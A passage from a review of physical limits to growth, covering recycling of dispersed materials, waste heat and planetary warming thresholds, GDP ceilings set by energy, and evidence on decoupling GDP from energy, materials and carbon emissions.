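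The physicist and economist Robert Ayres replied in 1999 that no such law exists. Under the second law of thermodynamics, dispersed matter will not gather itself, but the Earth receives a constant supply of energy from the Sun, and with enough energy people can separate any mixture. Ayres imagined all lost material going into a "wastebasket" of soil, water and landfill. As the wastebasket fills, people can mine it too, until they recover as much each year as they lose.

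Suppose the world uses 23 million tonnes of copper a year and loses 10% of it. If people can recover 0.1% of the dispersed copper each year, the dispersed stock stops growing at 2.3 billion tonnes, less than half of known and expected resources. If they can recover only 0.01%, the stock would have to reach 23 billion tonnes before it stopped growing, and those resources would run out first. Ayres is right that complete recycling is possible in principle, but its feasibility depends on how quickly people can recover very dilute material.

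The theoretical minimum of energy is surprisingly small. Extracting a substance from a very dilute mixture takes at least

*RT* ln(1/*x*)

per mole, where *R* is here the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *x* the substance's share of all the molecules. For a kilogram of copper dissolved in a million tonnes of water, this is about 0.9 megajoules, the energy in some 20 grams of petrol. Diluting the copper ten times further adds only 0.09 megajoules.

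But lifting a million tonnes of water by one metre takes 9,800 megajoules, and the energy needed rises tenfold with each tenfold dilution. Ordinary rock, with about 30 grams of copper per tonne, presents the same difficulty. To get today's copper output from it, miners would have to process about 770 billion tonnes a year, seven times the weight of everything that people now extract. At 20 kilowatt-hours a tonne, crushing and grinding it would use 9% of the world's energy supply, before any chemical separation. If copper ore ran out, miners could therefore still produce copper, but at a very high price and with enormous damage to the land.

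### Power density and material turnover

In *The Physics of Sustainability* (December 2025), Halloy and colleagues agreed with Georgescu-Roegen that the second law of thermodynamics rules out perfect industrial recycling. Ten months later, in *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints*, Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues (2026) made the more defensible claim that recovering dispersed material is "not impossible, but intrinsically rate-limited". They argued that beyond some level of throughput, materials disperse faster than a solar-powered economy can collect and purify them. They conclude that the world must reduce its total use of energy and materials, and switch to technologies that need little power and few purified metals.

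Fossil fuels provide concentrated energy, but sunlight is spread so thinly that matching one large power station takes 10 to 100 square kilometres of solar panels. Halloy and colleagues infer from this difference in power density, the power available per square metre, that industries which need intense power cannot last. This does not follow, because cables can bring electricity from a wide area to a single furnace, as they already do for aluminium smelters that run on hydropower. By Halloy and colleagues' own figures, solar electricity could supply at most about a thousand times present energy use. Supplying all of today's energy from panels would take roughly 0.1% to 1.3% of the world's land. That would require considerable land and materials, but it does not rule out industrial recycling.

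The argument about dispersal is stronger. Modern products mix many elements in tiny amounts, with up to 20 in a single steel alloy, and separating them takes labour, equipment and organisation as well as energy. But Halloy and colleagues do not estimate the throughput at which losses would overtake recovery, and acknowledge that nobody has determined these boundaries. Without that estimate, the argument cannot show that today's throughput is above the limit or how far it would have to fall.

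The living world's record fits Ayres's wastebasket quite well, though they offer it as proof that materials can circulate for billions of years on diffuse energy. Phosphorus washes into the sea, settles in sediments, and returns to the land only when geological forces lift those sediments. The cycle works because the losses are small, the store is huge, and life can continue through the millions of years that the return takes.

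An industrial economy cannot wait that long, but it can reduce its losses by making things last longer. Halloy and colleagues use steel and cement as their example. If a country maintains a constant 10 billion tonnes of buildings and each lasts 50 years, it has to replace 200 million tonnes a year. With 90% recovery, it loses 20 million tonnes a year. If the buildings last 100 years, both figures halve. Raising recovery to 95% while keeping the 50-year lifespan would reduce the loss by the same amount.

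## Energy supply and waste heat

With enough energy, people could extract copper from ordinary rock and recover almost any metal they had lost, so a limit on energy would matter more than a limit on any single mineral. Energy comes either from stocks of fuel or from flows, mainly sunlight. Nearly all of it turns into heat once people use it, and the Earth can shed extra heat only by becoming warmer.

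### Fuels and sunlight

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that the remaining coal, oil, natural gas and uranium contain about 644,000 exajoules of energy, including deposits that are not yet profitable to extract. This would last about 1,000 years at today's rate of energy use, but only about 140 years if use grew by 2.3% a year. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, could fuel fusion reactors if engineers make them commercially viable. The oceans hold enough of it for 25 billion years at today's rate of use, or about 880 years at 2.3% growth.

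Sunlight reaches the Earth at a rate of about 174,000 terawatts (TW), roughly 9,000 times the power people use. The practical limit is much lower because panels and turbines compete with farms, forests and cities for land. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) cites an estimate that solar, wind, hydropower and biomass together could supply between 200,000 and 1 million terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. The lower figure, equal to 720 exajoules (EJ), is only a fifth more than the world's present energy supply, and the higher figure is six times that supply.

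The fivefold range mostly reflects different judgements about how much land people would give up. By Halloy and colleagues' estimates of the land that solar panels need, producing the lower figure would take at most about 1.6% of the world's land.

The comparison with present supply also understates the potential of renewable electricity. About two thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as heat, according to the Energy Institute's review, and an electric car uses less than a third as much energy as one that burns fuel. A unit of electricity from the sun or wind can therefore often replace two or three units of fuel.

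### The heat balance

A planet settles at the temperature where it radiates as much energy as it receives. Sunlight strikes the Earth's disc, which has an area of π*r*², while the whole surface, 4π*r*², radiates heat. If people release additional heat at a rate *P*, the balance is

*F*(1 − *a*)π*r*² + *P* = 4π*r*²*σT*⁴.

Here *F* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and *a* is the albedo, the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.29. The constant *σ* comes from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, by which a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature *T*. Dividing by the Earth's surface area gives

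*F*(1 − *a*)/4 + *q* = *σT*⁴,

where *q* is the human heat release per square metre. The first term is 240 watts, and *q* is now about 0.04 watts. Solving for *T* gives 255 kelvin, or −18°C. The actual surface is about 33°C warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat, and Murphy simply adds this difference to the result.

Suppose energy use starts at today's 19 TW and grows by 2.3% a year, and all of it adds heat. The equation then gives these results:

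| Years from now | Energy use (TW) | Waste heat (watts per m²) | Warming from waste heat (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 190 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 1,900 | 4 | 1 |
| 300 | 19,000 | 37 | 9 |
| 400 | 190,000 | 373 | 67 |

For the surface to reach 100°C, *T* has to rise to 340 kelvin, at which the Earth radiates 758 watts per square metre. Sunlight supplies 240 of those watts, so people would have to supply the other 517, about 14,000 times what they release now. At 2.3% annual growth, that takes ln(14,000)/0.023, or about 415 years. Murphy, who starts from energy use in 2000, also gets just over 400 years.

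The time it would take the Earth to boil is inversely proportional to the growth rate. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that it would take 333 years at 3% growth and 67 years at 15%, the recent growth rate of electricity use by artificial intelligence. At 3% growth, people would have used only about 0.003% of the oceans' deuterium by then, so fuel would not run out first.

As with his sunlight calculation, Murphy does not expect this to happen. He thinks energy use will stop growing long before heat becomes a serious problem.

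Some comparisons of waste heat with the greenhouse effect mistakenly measure the two over different areas. Murphy compares waste heat of 0.1 watts per square metre with an imbalance of about 1 watt from greenhouse gases. But his waste heat figure is per square metre of the Earth's disc, while the greenhouse figure is per square metre of its surface, which is four times as large. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use the surface area for both and get 0.04 watts of waste heat against 2.7 watts of total extra heating from greenhouse gases, which makes waste heat about 1.5% as large. Correcting the area delays the estimated date at which waste heat would rival the greenhouse effect by about 60 years, if waste heat grows at 2.3% a year.

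The simple balance probably underestimates the warming, because it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. Climate scientists usually estimate that doubling carbon dioxide adds nearly 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by about 3°C, or 0.8°C for each watt per square metre. The simple balance gives less than 0.3°C for small amounts of heat. Even if waste heat warms the planet three times as much as the balance implies, any given level of warming arrives only about 50 years sooner.

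### Thresholds below boiling

Life would be in trouble well before the surface reached 100°C. Abbot and Malani replace boiling with the runaway greenhouse, in which a warming ocean evaporates, the vapour traps more heat, and the planet can no longer radiate as much energy as it absorbs. Climate models suggest that this would begin if sunlight became between 10% and 21% stronger. Treating waste heat as equivalent to extra sunlight, they calculate the time as

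*t* = (1/*k*) ln[*f*(1 − *a*)*F*/*p*₀],

where *k* is the growth rate of power use, *f* is the fractional increase in sunlight and *p*₀ is today's waste heat per square metre of the Earth's disc. With 2.3% growth the answer is about 300 years for either value of *f*.

People and ecosystems would reach their limits even sooner. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) calculates the power use that would warm the planet by 7°C and by 12°C. Heat stress would make parts of the world hardly habitable at 7°C of warming and large areas uninhabitable at 12°C. Balbi and Lingam add that rapid warming of only 6°C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity.

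| Threshold | Power use (TW) | Multiple of today's use | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kümmel's "heat barrier" | 300 | 16 | 120 | 280 |
| 7°C of warming | 12,000 | 630 | 280 | 640 |
| 12°C of warming | 22,000 | 1,200 | 310 | 710 |
| Runaway greenhouse | 12,000–26,000 | 650–1,400 | 280–310 | 650–720 |
| Surface at 100°C | 264,000 | 14,000 | 415 | 950 |

The lowest threshold, 300 TW, comes from *Entropy and the Limits to Growth* (Kümmel, 2024). At that level, waste heat would noticeably affect the climate. Spread over the Earth, it would amount to 0.6 watts per square metre, less than a quarter of the extra heating that greenhouse gases already cause. Kümmel calls this threshold the ultimate thermodynamic limit to growth in the biosphere, which is too strong, because an economy could go well past it.

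Mullan and Haqq-Misra emphasise that the power use at each threshold does not depend on how fast people reach it. Slower growth delays reaching a threshold, but people can avoid it only if heat release stops growing.

### Why sunlight adds less heat than fusion

The calculations above assume that all energy use adds heat to the Earth's surface. That is true of coal, uranium and deuterium, whose energy would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. But sunlight that falls on dark ground becomes heat with or without a solar panel. The panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat later, in a factory or a kitchen. The energy in wind and falling water also becomes heat, with or without a turbine.

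Solar panels can still warm the planet by absorbing light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. If the Earth's albedo is *A* and that of the panels is *A*ₛ, Balbi and Lingam put the extra heat at

*Q* = *P*(*A* − *A*ₛ)/(1 − *A*ₛ),

where *P* is the power that the panels produce. For perfectly black panels and an albedo of 0.3, the extra heat is 30% of the power.

Balbi and Lingam call this a lower bound because it assumes that panels convert all the light they absorb. Real panels must absorb much more light to produce the same amount of electricity. For example, a panel that converts 20% of the light that strikes it and reflects 5% needs five units of sunlight to produce one unit of electricity, and it absorbs 4.75 of them. Desert sand that reflects 30% would have absorbed 3.5 units, so the panel absorbs 1.25 units more than the sand would have.

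| Source of one unit of electricity | Extra heat on Earth (units) |
|---|---|
| Fission or fusion plant that converts a third of its heat | 3 |
| Solar power beamed down from space | At least 1 |
| Perfect panel, in Balbi and Lingam's formula | 0.3 |
| Real panel on pale desert | 1.25 |
| Real panel on dark ground that reflects 10% | 0.25 |

Solar power thus has a clear advantage, but that advantage depends on where people put the panels. Even at the higher estimate of supply, 1 million TWh a year, renewable energy would add at most a few tenths of a watt of heat per square metre. An economy that ran only on renewable energy would run short of land long before it overheated the planet.

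Sunlight does not allow unlimited growth either. If heat release fell to 30% of power use, growth in power use of 2.3% a year would return it to its earlier level in about 50 years. If perfect panels covered the whole planet and reflected nothing, people could use all 174,000 TW of incoming sunlight, but the Earth would be roughly 25°C warmer.

### Hein and Rudelle's four ceilings

Physicists had calculated limits on energy use since the 1960s. Hein and Rudelle converted them into limits on GDP, using world data for 1960 to 2015. Their best fit, restated with 2017 as the base year, is

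*G*/*G*₂₀₁₇ = 0.928 (*E*/*E*₂₀₁₇)^1.48,

where *G* is world GDP and *E* is annual energy production, 162,000 TWh in 2017. Doubling energy production multiplies GDP by 2^1.48, or about 2.8.

Hein and Rudelle's model rules out growth with no increase in energy use, but it builds in relative decoupling, although they write that it does not allow for decoupling. In the model, GDP scales with energy use to the power of 1.48. If GDP grows by 2% a year, energy use grows by 2/1.48, or 1.35%, so energy use per unit of GDP falls by about 0.65% a year. The exponent matches the longer record well. Energy Institute figures show that output grew 14-fold and energy use sixfold over 75 years, which implies an exponent of ln 14/ln 6, or 1.47.

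They next argue that at 7°C above preindustrial levels, heat stress and other damage would prevent any further economic growth. Warming from both greenhouse gases and waste heat counts toward this limit. In their climate model, each addition of waste heat equal to 1% of incoming sunlight causes 1.14°C of warming. If greenhouse gases cause 2°C of warming, waste heat can add 5°C before warming reaches the limit. That takes heat equal to 4.4% of incoming sunlight, or about 400 times the energy production of 2017. If greenhouse gases cause 5°C, waste heat can add only 2°C.

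The four scenarios combine good or poor climate policy with the presence or absence of a new large-scale energy source, such as fusion or solar power from satellites. All four assume that fossil fuels are gone. In the scenarios with good policy, renewables also reach the higher estimate of their potential.

| Scenario | GDP ceiling (2017 = 1) | Year reached at 1% growth | At 2% growth | At 3% growth |
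|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor policy, no new energy source | 1.3 | 2042 | 2030 | 2025 |
| Good policy, no new energy source | 14 | 2284 | 2151 | 2107 |
| Poor policy, new energy source | 1,784 | 2769 | 2395 | 2270 |
| Good policy, new energy source | 7,003 | 2907 | 2464 | 2317 |

The world economy has almost reached the lowest ceiling, which before rounding is 1.27 times the 2017 level of output. By World Bank growth rates, output in 2025 was about 1.23 times its 2017 level, and the bank's forecast for 2026 would bring it to 1.26. Growth need not stop at the ceiling, because the scenario describes an economy without fossil fuels, which still provide 86% of the world's energy supply. The ceiling is better understood as an estimate of a sustainable maximum. If it were right, the world could not phase out fossil fuels and keep growing unless it found more land for renewables or a new source of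 energy.

Hein and Rudelle's estimate is probably too low because they count a unit of renewable energy as equal to a unit of fuel. If each unit of renewable energy replaced two units of fuel, the lowest ceiling would rise from 1.3 to about 3.5, and the ceiling for good policy without a new energy source would rise from 14 to nearly 40.

The two highest ceilings depend on climate physics and on the choice of 7°C. Hein and Rudelle find that less favourable versions of the climate model lower the top ceiling from 7,003 to as little as 4,523. At the usual estimate of 0.8°C per watt, it would be about 2,000. Growth of 2% a year would then reach that ceiling about 60 years earlier, a small difference over four centuries.

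The temperature limit is a judgement. In the model, output grows undamaged until warming reaches 7°C and then stops growing. Actual damage would increase gradually, as it does in DICE, so growth could slow long before that point. But a rich society with new technology might tolerate more heat. If people accepted 10°C, the ceiling on output under poor policy with a new energy source would rise to about the same level as the ceiling under good policy. If they accepted only 5°C, greenhouse warming under poor policy would already reach the limit, and fusion could not raise output at all.

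### Abbot and Malani's model of innovation

Abbot and Malani also use a second model, in which power is one of several inputs and better technology can take its place. Output depends on the productivity of all inputs together, on capital, on labour and on power, and the exponent of power is only 0.02. They assume that output, capital and the workforce keep growing at their recent rates. Power use must then make up whatever productivity, capital and labour do not provide:

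growth of power = (growth of output − contributions of productivity, capital and labour) / 0.02.

Because the shortfall in productivity growth is divided by 0.02, power use has to grow 5 percentage points faster for every 0.1 percentage points of shortfall. Tiny changes in innovation therefore move the date when waste heat limits growth by centuries.

Productivity *Z* grows through new ideas, at the rate

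growth of *Z* = *cL*/*Z*^*β*,

where *L* is the workforce and *c* is a constant. A larger workforce has more ideas. The number *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. In the long run, productivity growth settles at the growth rate of the workforce, about 1.05% a year in their data, divided by *β*.

| *β* | Long-run productivity growth | Time until the heat limit |
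|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.16% | Never |
| 1.0 | 1.05% | More than 1,000 years |
| 1.045 (matches past growth) | 1.00% | About 300 years |
| 1.1 | 0.95% | Less than 200 years |
| 2.5 | 0.42% | Less than 100 years |

Abbot and Malani conclude that growth may continue for a thousand years or more, but the uncertainty is very large. They take their values of *β* from a study of American industries, firms and farming, with estimates ranging from 0.9 to 7.2 and a median of 2.5. Most of that range therefore leads to an early heat limit.

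The early dates are not believable, however. To overheat the planet within a century, power use would have to grow by more than 9% a year on average, and with *β* at 2.5 it would eventually have to grow by about 30% a year. Nobody would build power stations that fast to make up for a shortage of new ideas. Output growth would slow instead, but the model assumes that it doesn't. Both the short and long horizons are therefore poor guides to when the heat limit would arrive. They do show that the date depends on future innovation, which physics can do little to predict.

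In this model, a shrinking workforce can postpone the limit by slowing economic growth, but a faster-growing workforce can also postpone it by producing more ideas.

Their simpler calculation uses the identity linking power to population, income and energy productivity, and gives steadier results. They estimate that the heat limit is 1,500 to 2,000 years away if population stays constant and income and energy productivity follow their historical trends.

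### Curtis and Lugauer's model of heat damage

*Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) combines Murphy's heat balance with a model similar to DICE, in which warming from waste heat reduces both the level of output and productivity growth. Heat release equals output divided by *Γ*, a measure of heat-saving technology. *Γ* rises when people get more value from each unit of energy, switch to sources that add less heat, or move production into space.

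Without heat damage, output would grow by 1.9% a year. If *Γ* improves more slowly than that, heat release rises, the planet warms, and the damage slows growth until output grows only as fast as *Γ*. Heat release and temperature then stay constant. If *Γ* improves by 0.4% a year, for example, damage has to reduce growth by 1.5 percentage points, which in the model takes nearly 10°C of warming. If *Γ* improves faster than 1.9% a year, waste heat causes no damage.

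The table gives the loss of output per person compared with an economy that suffers no heat damage. The figures in brackets show output after this loss as a multiple of its 2022 level.

| Year | No heat-saving progress | Progress of 0.4% a year | Progress of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 1.5% (4.3) | 0.7% (4.3) | 0.02% (4.3) |
| 2200 | 39% (17) | 19% (23) | 3% (28) |
| 2300 | 86% (27) | 67% (63) | 19% (150) |
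| 2400 | 97.5% (31) | 91% (110) | 50% (620) |
| 2500 | 99.6% (32) | 97.8% (180) | 75% (2,000) |
| 2600 | 99.94% (32) | 99.5% (270) | 89% (5,800) |

Even with no heat-saving progress, output per person levels off at about 32 times its 2022 level rather than collapsing. The percentages look catastrophic because they are measured against an undamaged economy that would be more than 50,000 times its present size by 2600.

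The dates are almost certainly too early. Curtis and Lugauer report 1–2°C of warming from waste heat by 2100, but with actual energy use, Murphy's equation gives only a few hundredths of a degree. Their results imply that people already release roughly forty times as much heat as they actually do, possibly because Curtis and Lugauer chose the starting value to match today's surface temperature instead of measured energy use. With the actual amount of heat, the losses in the first column would arrive about two centuries later, and output would level off at more than 1,000 times its present size.

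This error does not affect the result about long-run growth, which follows from the structure of the model. But that result depends on damage continuing to slow productivity growth at 7–12°C of warming, far beyond the range for which economists designed such damage functions. The model also holds saving and innovation fixed. Curtis and Lugauer acknowledge that if heat began to stop growth, heat-saving inventions would become very profitable and people would probably invest more in them. American firms responded similarly to expensive oil in the 1970s.

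### Whether efficiency depends on growth in energy use

These studies use much the same physics but make different assumptions about how output per unit of heat will change. Murphy's boiling calculation extrapolates the growth of energy use without modeling output. In Hein and Rudelle's equation, output per unit of energy rises only when energy use rises, so GDP stops growing once energy use reaches its limit. In Curtis and Lugauer's model, heat-saving technology improves every year regardless, so growth slows to the rate of that improvement but doesn't end. Abbot and Malani make the improvement depend on the workforce and the difficulty of finding ideas, so their answer ranges from decades to never.

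The historical record does not show whether Hein and Rudelle's assumption or Curtis and Lugauer's is correct, because energy use and energy productivity have risen together for decades. Testing them against data would require a long period in which energy use stopped growing while the world economy was otherwise healthy, and that has not happened.

Curtis and Lugauer's baseline assumes progress of 0.4% a year, about a third of the 1.1–1.2% a year at which output per unit of energy has grown. If progress were 1.2% a year, long-run growth in their model would also be 1.2%.

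More efficient machines alone could not sustain this pace for long. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80–90% efficient and that the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. He expects much less than a tenfold improvement in most uses. Even Hein and Rudelle's highest ceiling would require a larger gain than that. It combines a 7,000-fold rise in GDP with a roughly 400-fold rise in energy, so each unit of energy would have to yield about 17 times as much output. The rest of the gain would have to come from people spending more on things that need little energy.

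Energy use may also stop growing for reasons unrelated to heat. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) examines ten scenarios for the next thousand years. In all of them, energy use stays below a "luminosity limit", which rises as a society spreads into a larger region of space. For a society confined to the Earth, the limit is the sunlight that reaches the planet. Balbi and Lingam note that half of the scenarios have no growth. The scenarios are imagined futures without assigned probabilities, but they show that a technically advanced society need not use ever more energy.

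### Shading the Earth

If waste heat became a problem, people could try to offset it by blocking some sunlight. They could spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would need no technical breakthrough, or place mirrors in space. Hein and Rudelle calculate that blocking 2% of sunlight would triple the GDP ceiling in the scenario with poor climate policy and a new energy source. The mirrors would weigh about 10 million tonnes. At 2% growth, however, the economy would grow from the old ceiling to the new one in less than 60 years.

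Abbot and Malani calculate that blocking all sunlight would let people release 758 watts of heat per square metre, instead of 517, before the surface reached 100°C. At 2.3% annual growth in energy use, this would delay boiling by only 17 years. If the limit were 7°C of warming, blocking sunlight would gain about a century, but the world would have no daylight, crops or solar power.

Shading would work much better if energy use levelled off. A fixed amount of waste heat needs only a fixed amount of shade, although people would have to maintain the mirrors or replace the particles indefinitely. The particles are also controversial because nobody can fully predict their effects on the climate.

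### Moving industry off the Earth

The heat limit applies only to energy that people use on Earth. Solar power collected in space and beamed down would still count toward the limit, because it becomes heat on Earth. To avoid the limit, people would have to use the energy in space and send back only products or services, as communication satellites already do on a tiny scale. Kümmel regards space manufacturing, which the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in the 1970s, as the way past the limit. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, call solar collection in space the obvious next step if energy demand keeps growing.

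Abbot and Malani agree that moving power generation or industry off the planet could make the waste heat argument irrelevant, even if people stayed on Earth. But Hein and Rudelle calculate that if the Earth's economy stopped growing at its ceiling while total output kept growing by 1% a year, the space economy would be larger than the Earth's after 70 years. They cite one plan for a large space economy that would cost the equivalent of 30% of world GDP in 2000, far more than governments and firms spend on research and development. They think an economy that had used up most of its heat allowance through greenhouse warming might be too small to afford the move.

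## How far GDP has separated from energy, materials and emissions

If the Earth limits how much energy people can use, output can keep growing only if each unit of energy yields more of it. The same applies to materials. Economists use the word decoupling when GDP grows faster than throughput. In relative decoupling, throughput still rises, but more slowly than GDP. In absolute decoupling, it falls while GDP grows. If GDP grows at the rate *g* and intensity (throughput per unit of GDP) falls at the rate *i*, throughput changes each year by the factor

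(1 + *g*)(1 − *i*).

Throughput therefore shrinks only if the fractional fall in intensity, *i*, is greater than *g*/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the growth rate of GDP. At ordinary growth rates, this threshold is almost the same as *g*. When GDP grows by 3.1%, for example, intensity has to fall by more than 3.0%.

### World figures up to 2026

| Flow | Period | GDP growth | Fall in intensity | Change in the flow |
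|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material extraction | Yearly average since 1970 | About 3% | About 0.7% | +2.3% |
| Energy demand | 2025 | 3.1% | 1.7% | +1.3% |
| Energy-related carbon dioxide | 2025 | 3.1% | 2.6% | +0.4% |
| Fossil carbon dioxide | 2026 (projected) | 2.5% | 2.8% | −0.4% |

The 2025 figures come from the IEA. The 2026 projection comes from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), which this report combines with the World Bank's growth forecast.

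Energy intensity would have had to fall about 70% faster than it did in 2025 to keep energy demand level. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* puts the average improvement at about 1.3% a year from 2019 to 2024, down from nearly 2% a year in the 2010s. A United Nations goal calls for roughly 3% a year, but with GDP growing by 3.1%, even that would only keep energy demand about level.

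Carbon dioxide has separated from GDP much further, and most of the change is recent. *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020) reports that world GDP and carbon dioxide emissions both grew by 2.8% a year between 2000 and 2014, so carbon intensity did not improve. Over the past decade, total emissions, including those from deforestation, have grown by only 0.3% a year, according to the Global Carbon Project.

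The projected fall in fossil emissions in 2026 is weak evidence that they have peaked. Much of the fall comes from lower oil use, which is largely due to the conflict in Iran. But emissions from peat fires and forest damage rose, so total carbon dioxide emissions are on course to increase from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026*, also caution that fossil emissions have not yet begun a consistent decline.

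Materials have separated from GDP the least. World GDP grew 27-fold between 1900 and 2010 while material extraction grew 11-fold, according to one of the studies that Haberl and colleagues reviewed. The stock of buildings, roads and machines grew 23-fold, almost as fast as GDP, and maintaining it takes more materials every year. *The Physical Economy of the United States of America* reports a similar pattern over 135 years, in which US material use rose 18-fold and energy use 37-fold while the economy grew almost a hundredfold.

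Recent data on materials are harder to get. The UN series in Our World in Data's *Material footprint per gross domestic product* (2026) ends in 2022. *Supply Chain Factors Contributing to Improved Material Flow Indicators* says that world material use has been level since 2014, but the UN Statistics Division's *Responsible consumption and production* says it is still rising. The UN's account fits better with the growth in extraction to 106 billion tonnes a year.

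### Accounting for trade

A country can appear to use less material in production-based accounts by importing goods it used to make, because these accounts cover only what people use or emit within its borders. Consumption-based accounts, or footprints, cover what producers anywhere in the world use or emit to supply the country's final purchases.

Suppose a carmaker needs $5,000 worth of steel for one car, and steelmakers use 20 cents' worth of steel to make each dollar's worth. Steelmakers must make a total of $5,000/(1 − 0.2), or $6,250, worth of steel for the car. If each dollar's worth of steel takes 2 kilograms of ore and coal, the car takes 12.5 tonnes of raw material, although it weighs 1.5 tonnes.

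Domestic material consumption, a common production-based measure, is the weight of what a country extracts plus what it imports minus what it exports. If a country builds a 1.5-tonne car from 12.5 tonnes of ore and coal that it mines itself, its domestic material consumption is 12.5 tonnes. If it closes its mines and factories and imports the finished car, the figure drops to 1.5 tonnes. Its material footprint is 12.5 tonnes in both cases, because that measure includes the raw materials extracted abroad to make its imports.

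Researchers do this calculation for the whole world economy with the formula

footprint = **m**(**I** − **A**)⁻¹**y**.

Here **y** lists a country's final purchases, **A** is a table of what every industry in every country buys from every other per dollar of output, and **m** lists the raw materials extracted per dollar of output. **I** is the identity matrix, which corresponds to the 1 in the steel example.

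*The material footprint of nations* (Wiedmann, Schandl and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to 186 countries. Measured by domestic material consumption, the United States, Japan and the European Union had achieved relative decoupling over two decades, and the United Kingdom had achieved absolute decoupling. But the material footprints of all four had grown roughly in step with GDP, according to the University of New South Wales' *The true raw material footprint of nations* (2013). South Africa was the only country whose footprint fell while its economy grew.

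Wiedmann and colleagues also found that countries with a 10% higher GDP have, on average, a 6% larger material footprint. This comparison between countries does not show what happens to a single country as it grows, so it is not evidence of relative decoupling over time and need not contradict the result for rich countries.

Correcting for trade affects trends in carbon dioxide less than trends in material use, even where a country's carbon footprint differs greatly from its territorial emissions. *Do material efficiency improvements backfire?* reports that Austria's carbon footprint in 2015 was 88 million tonnes, compared with 65 million tonnes emitted within its borders. Its material footprint exceeded domestic extraction by a similar proportion. Yet several rich countries have reduced both their carbon footprints and their territorial emissions, while hardly any have done the same for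 materials.

A gap between the two accounts can arise even if a country has not moved its factories abroad, as Haberl and colleagues point out. A country with clean power stations can have a large carbon footprint because its trading partners burn coal. Using footprints does not change the world totals in the table above, since every import is another country's export.

### What 835 studies found

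To find out how common decoupling is, Haberl and colleagues searched for studies published up to June 2019. They found 11,609 references, removed duplicates and irrelevant work, and reviewed the remaining 835. The review covers only studies of past data, not forecasts or models of future technology.

Relative decoupling was common for materials, carbon dioxide and total greenhouse gases, but absolute decoupling was rare. Where material use fell, the economy was usually growing very slowly or in recession. The best exception was a group of 18 countries, identified in one study, whose carbon dioxide emissions fell between 2005 and 2015 by both territorial and consumption-based accounts, at a median rate of 2.4% a year. Almost half of the reduction came from a smaller share of fossil fuels in energy use, and just over a third from lower energy use. Policies to promote renewables and efficiency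 contributed, but so did slow GDP growth of 1–2% a year.

Haberl and colleagues also calculated elasticities from the latest ten years of data. In richer countries, a 1% increase in GDP was associated with a median increase of 0.4% in territorial carbon dioxide emissions. In poorer countries, most measures of resource use and emissions rose about as fast as GDP. This is a problem for the world as a whole, because most future growth in demand for housing, roads and power is likely to be in poorer countries.

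The review's most pessimistic finding concerns useful exergy. Exergy is the maximum mechanical work that a given quantity of energy can do. A kilowatt-hour of electricity contains a full kilowatt-hour of exergy, but a kilowatt-hour of heat at 80°C, in surroundings at 20°C, contains only 0.17 kilowatt-hours (1 − 293/353, with temperatures in kelvin). Useful exergy is what remains after losses in engines, boilers and other equipment, so it measures the work that energy actually does in an economy.

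A study of four countries found that useful exergy per unit of GDP began to fall in the 1970s, and another study found that it has fallen in Britain since 1960. Haberl and colleagues included both studies in their review, so their conclusion that GDP has not decoupled from useful exergy is too strong. That conclusion would mean that economies have saved primary energy (the energy in fuel, sunlight and so on before conversion) mainly by wasting less of it, which cannot continue indefinitely because no conversion can be more than 100% efficient. Few studies measure useful exergy, and they have to estimate it because no statistical office reports it.

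In their review, Haberl and colleagues conclude that past rates of decoupling will not produce large, rapid cuts in resource use or emissions. They add that success will not necessarily stay rare just because it has been rare in the past. The years since 2019 have supported this second point for carbon, with Global Carbon Project researchers now reporting falling emissions in dozens of countries.

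### Whether rich countries are cutting emissions fast enough

In *Is green growth happening?*, Vogel and Hickel (2023) found that 11 of 36 rich countries had GDP growth every year from 2013 to 2019 while their consumption-based carbon dioxide emissions declined. To set a more demanding test than falling emissions, they gave each country a share of the remaining global carbon budget in proportion to its population. This budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit with a 50% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C.

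| Rate per year | Achieved, 2013–2019 | Needed by 2025 | Needed by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in emissions, average of the 11 countries | 1.6% | 30% | 38% |
| Cut in emissions, United Kingdom | 3.1% | 16% | 22% |
| Fall in carbon intensity, United Kingdom | 5.3% | 17.4% | 23.9% |
| Fall in carbon intensity, Sweden | 3.4% | 12.8% | 18.6% |

At the rates achieved, the 11 countries would take an average of 223 years to cut their emissions by 95%, and would emit 27 times their fair share in that time. A country that cut emissions by exactly 1.6% a year would take about 186 years, but the average is higher because the slowest countries would take up to 369. Vogel and Hickel conclude that nobody should call such growth green. Even to limit warming to 1.7°C, the countries would have had to cut emissions, on average, more than eight times as fast by 2025.

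There has been little sign of such an acceleration. The Global Carbon Project expects territorial emissions in 2026 to fall by 1.5% in the European Union, 1.3% in the United States and 1% in Japan. In 2025, emissions in advanced economies rose by 0.5%, though the IEA estimates that they would have fallen by 0.5% with normal weather.

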